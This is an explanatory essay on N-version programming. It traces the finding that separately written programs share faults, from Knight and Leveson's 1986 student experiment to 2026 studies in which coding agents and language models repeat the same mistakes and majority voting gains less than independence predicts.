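Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. They borrowed the idea from hardware, where a system can keep working if one of three identical parts breaks. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Some systems ran two programs and treated disagreement between them as an alarm. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes one on the Airbus A310 that compared the outputs of two programs controlling the wing flaps and disconnected itself if the outputs stayed too far apart. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. Both systems could fall back to a safe state, but only if the programs disagreed.

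Other engineers wanted to use pairs of programs for testing. They would run both on a huge number of inputs and treat every matching output as correct, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could not have found a mistake that both programs shared.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data, check 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

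Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the same tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results differed from the corresponding result of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs.

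Programs from different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one student checked for only one of these cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. Whenever the second program failed, the first did too.

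Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Avizienis and some of his former students objected that their experiments, which used a more careful development process, had not given the same result. According to Shape of Code, other researchers replicated the result, although the share of common faults varied and later participants made far fewer errors.

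### Why separate work does not make failures independent

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. If most programmers handle ordinary inputs correctly but many get a few difficult ones wrong, their failures will be concentrated on those few.

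They describe the difficulty of an input by the share of all possible programs for the task that would fail on it:

```text
θ(x) = probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x

one program fails:         average of θ(x)
two programs both fail:    average of θ(x)²
                           = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)
```

If θ(x) is the probability that a program fails on input x, two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The independence model leaves out the variance, so it is right only if every input is equally hard.

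For example, suppose 80 of the 100 tasks from the start of this section are easy and both models get them all right. Each model has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 wrong, independently of the other model. On average, each model makes 10 mistakes, and both are wrong on 5 tasks. If each hard task is a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the models agree on 90 tasks and are wrong on 5 of them, as before.

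But on the hard tasks alone, the models agree on only 10, and they are wrong on half of those. The 5.6% is low because it includes the easy tasks, which didn't need a second opinion. This pattern can arise just because some tasks are harder than others, even if the models don't reason in similar ways.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they worked through invented cases. In one, all programs handle the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, just under that figure, and at most 10% of programs fail on any one of the remaining inputs. An engineer would need 17 programs to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. Under the independence model, five would be enough.

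Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote among three fails on it 65% of the time, and adding more voters raises that rate. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting does at least as well as a single program on average if no input makes more than half of the programs fail.

They also point out that independence concerns the average pair of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, in which case comparing them reveals every failure. But a team can't know in advance whether it has such a pair.

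### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of the students. They used the original specification, an acceptance test of the same size and a million random inputs. Five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, ran 23 models. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test.

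| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This ratio understates the problem, because the worst program failed so often that its failures would overlap with others' by chance. The 17 Rust programs, which don't include the worst one, had 419 shared failures, compared with about 5 expected if failures were independent.

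Ron and colleagues then compared the programs in pairs, using a correlation that is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. It can't be calculated if either program never failed, which left 158 of the 907 pairs from different agent systems. In 87 of those 158 pairs, or about 10% of all 907, the correlation was exactly 1.

Their counts imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, although they came from several companies' models and were spread over all three languages. Across all pairs of programs, 121 had identical failures. A group of 16 programs accounts for 120 of those pairs, and two other programs form the remaining one. No other grouping of the 21 gives 121 pairs.

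### The wrong circle

The cause was mostly one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To answer this, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circumcircle instead, which is the circle that passes through all three points. The two are the same for some triangles but not for flat ones:

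```text
points:                      (0, 0), (8, 0), (4, 2)
smallest enclosing circle:   centre (4, 0),  radius 4
circumcircle:                centre (4, −3), radius 5
```

These points fit inside a circle of radius 4.5, but a program that uses the circumcircle returns that they don't. The mistake gives a wrong result only if the given radius lies between the two values and no other points determine the result, so it caused 419 failures in a million inputs. A program with this fault has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

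Suppose a team compared two of these 16 programs. Every result is true or false, so if both programs have only this fault, their wrong results match, and the team could run all million inputs and see no difference. If the team picked the second program at random from the other 47, that program would have the same fault about a third of the time. In the other cases, the comparison could usually expose the fault, but the team would need about 7,150 random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting one of the 419 that trigger it.

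Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems mistaken for the circles, since the question has a definite answer and the programs got it wrong. The explanation better fits two other conditions, which involve angles. The programmer can measure an angle from either side, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification requires all comparisons to use limited precision, so the two methods can give different results in borderline cases. The same limited precision had caused errors for four students in 1986, when they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves.

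The specification has been public since the 1980s, so models may have learned from the same published solutions. If so, they might share fewer mistakes on a private task, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

### What voting in threes gained

The same programs also provide the best argument for using several versions. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took a majority vote within each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

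Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173 instead of 387. Voting dealt with it very well because hardly any of its failures coincided with another program's. No group of three failed more than 419 times.

Voting removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but it did not correct the circumcircle fault when two of them had it. About a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 programs that failed together, and each of these groups fails on all 419 inputs.

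A group with no failures in a million tests could still fail on up to about three inputs in a million, at the usual 95% confidence. That is good enough for most software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that programs fail independently when lives depend on them. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million. To confirm this with the same confidence, an engineer would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure, and the right answer to each test.

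A team checking a code change usually has only two programs, too few for a vote, and wants to merge one rather than run three side by side for years.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

That experiment used only one specification, which could be unusual, and each model wrote only one program per language. A larger July 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three ways of prompting. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompting method. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had done with an acceptance test.

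For each pair of programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests, the expected number of shared failures is 6 × 6 / 30, or 1.2. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% of pairs did, and the overlap was also stronger.

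They then measured how much this overlap reduces the benefit of voting. A program, or a vote, counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. The measure, *redundancy effectiveness*, compares the improvement that voting achieved with the improvement it would have achieved if failures were independent:

```text
gain      = result of the vote − average result of its programs
headroom  = expected result with independent failures − the same average

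redundancy effectiveness = sum of gains / sum of headrooms
```

Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None is fully correct, so their average score is 0. If their failures were independent, at least two of the three would pass a given test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. They would do so on all ten tests with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75, so the headroom is 0.75. If all three fail the same test, the vote fails too and the gain is 0. If they fail three different tests, the vote passes every test and the gain is 1. The ratio is undefined for a group with almost no headroom, so the researchers add up many groups before dividing.

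| Programs in the group | Groups of three | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| From the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| In the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| From the same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and going from three programs to five hardly changed that. The share of correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Changing the model made the most difference, and changing the prompt almost none. Groups of programs in one language could still mix models, which helps explain why they did better than groups from one model.

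GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most from voting, at 0.59 for groups of three. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. A team that wants one good program may gain more from picking the best model than from adding a weaker one to a vote.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they considered the overall size of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. The researchers call this an illusion of diversity. The different patterns still help slightly when a team compares outputs, because programs that fail on different inputs will disagree somewhere, even if their errors have the same cause.

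Some of the shared failures would also be easy to notice. On another problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. A team comparing two of these programs would see that neither had finished, but it would not notice an error if both returned the same wrong number. The study counts both timeouts and wrong answers as shared failures, so it probably overstates how often programs agree on a wrong answer.

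### Choosing the second author

Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that the second program should come from a different model. Two programs from the same model share the most mistakes, and asking for an unusual solution or another language reduces this overlap less than switching models does. This fits the earlier finding that agreement among Claude 4 Sonnet's programs was little evidence that they were correct.

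But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, when both programs in a pair had faults, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in several collections of test results. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

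That paper also finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, while in Nogueira and colleagues' study the stronger models had less in common with the others. Both results may be right, since the two studies measure different things on different tasks. Accurate models' errors may be more correlated because these models get only the most misleading questions wrong, including some where the official answer is mistaken.

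In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. These figures don't apply directly to code, because two wrong programs can differ in many more ways than two wrong multiple-choice answers.

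*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes a similar problem with code, however. Models often converge on the same incorrect solution, and choosing the most common one then picks the mistake, which the paper calls the "popularity trap". A reviewer model may not help, since earlier models also accepted other models' near-correct programs.

Variety is most useful when it targets a known source of error. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used models to rewrite C functions and kept a rewrite only if a tool could prove that it matched the original. The versions guard against compiler bugs, because a bug triggered by one version is unlikely to affect all the others. They don't protect against a mistake in the original function, because every version copies it.

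The same limit applies to task descriptions. Wang and Zhu's reworded prompts about "duplicates" led to programs that outvoted the correct one. A different model is unlikely to help here, because it would probably follow the same natural reading. The person who wrote the request would have to spot the problem.

### Shared mistakes in real codebases

Neither 2026 study used changes to an existing codebase. The missile task is a single function with a detailed specification, and contest problems have one right answer for each input. Nogueira and colleagues argue that programs are more likely to fail independently on such tasks than on real software, where requirements are vaguer. This is plausible for mistakes caused by misreading the requirements, but larger tasks also offer more ways to go wrong, which could make mistakes more varied. The surrounding code could instead make mistakes more alike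 by leading every model to the same obvious edit.

There are some signs of shared mistakes in more realistic work. In the Django task about PostgreSQL passwords, 25 patches from leading agents left out the same conversion to a string, although the request arguably didn't require it. When Trail of Bits asked three companies' models to translate a C function, all the models changed what happens at the largest number. But these are single examples, chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how often models share mistakes.

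The newest Claude models in Ron and colleagues' experiment were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. The result that matters to a team is the share of agreeing pairs that are wrong. To measure it for current models, researchers would give several of them the same repository tasks, without showing any model the others' patches. They would then run each pair of patches on the same inputs and check the pairs that behave alike against strong tests and human judgement.

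A small study would leave the error rate too uncertain. If 5 of 90 agreeing pairs were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%. With 25 wrong out of 450, the range would narrow to between 4% and 8%. The researchers should also report hard tasks and vague tasks separately, because a low overall rate could come entirely from easy tasks that either model would have got right alone.
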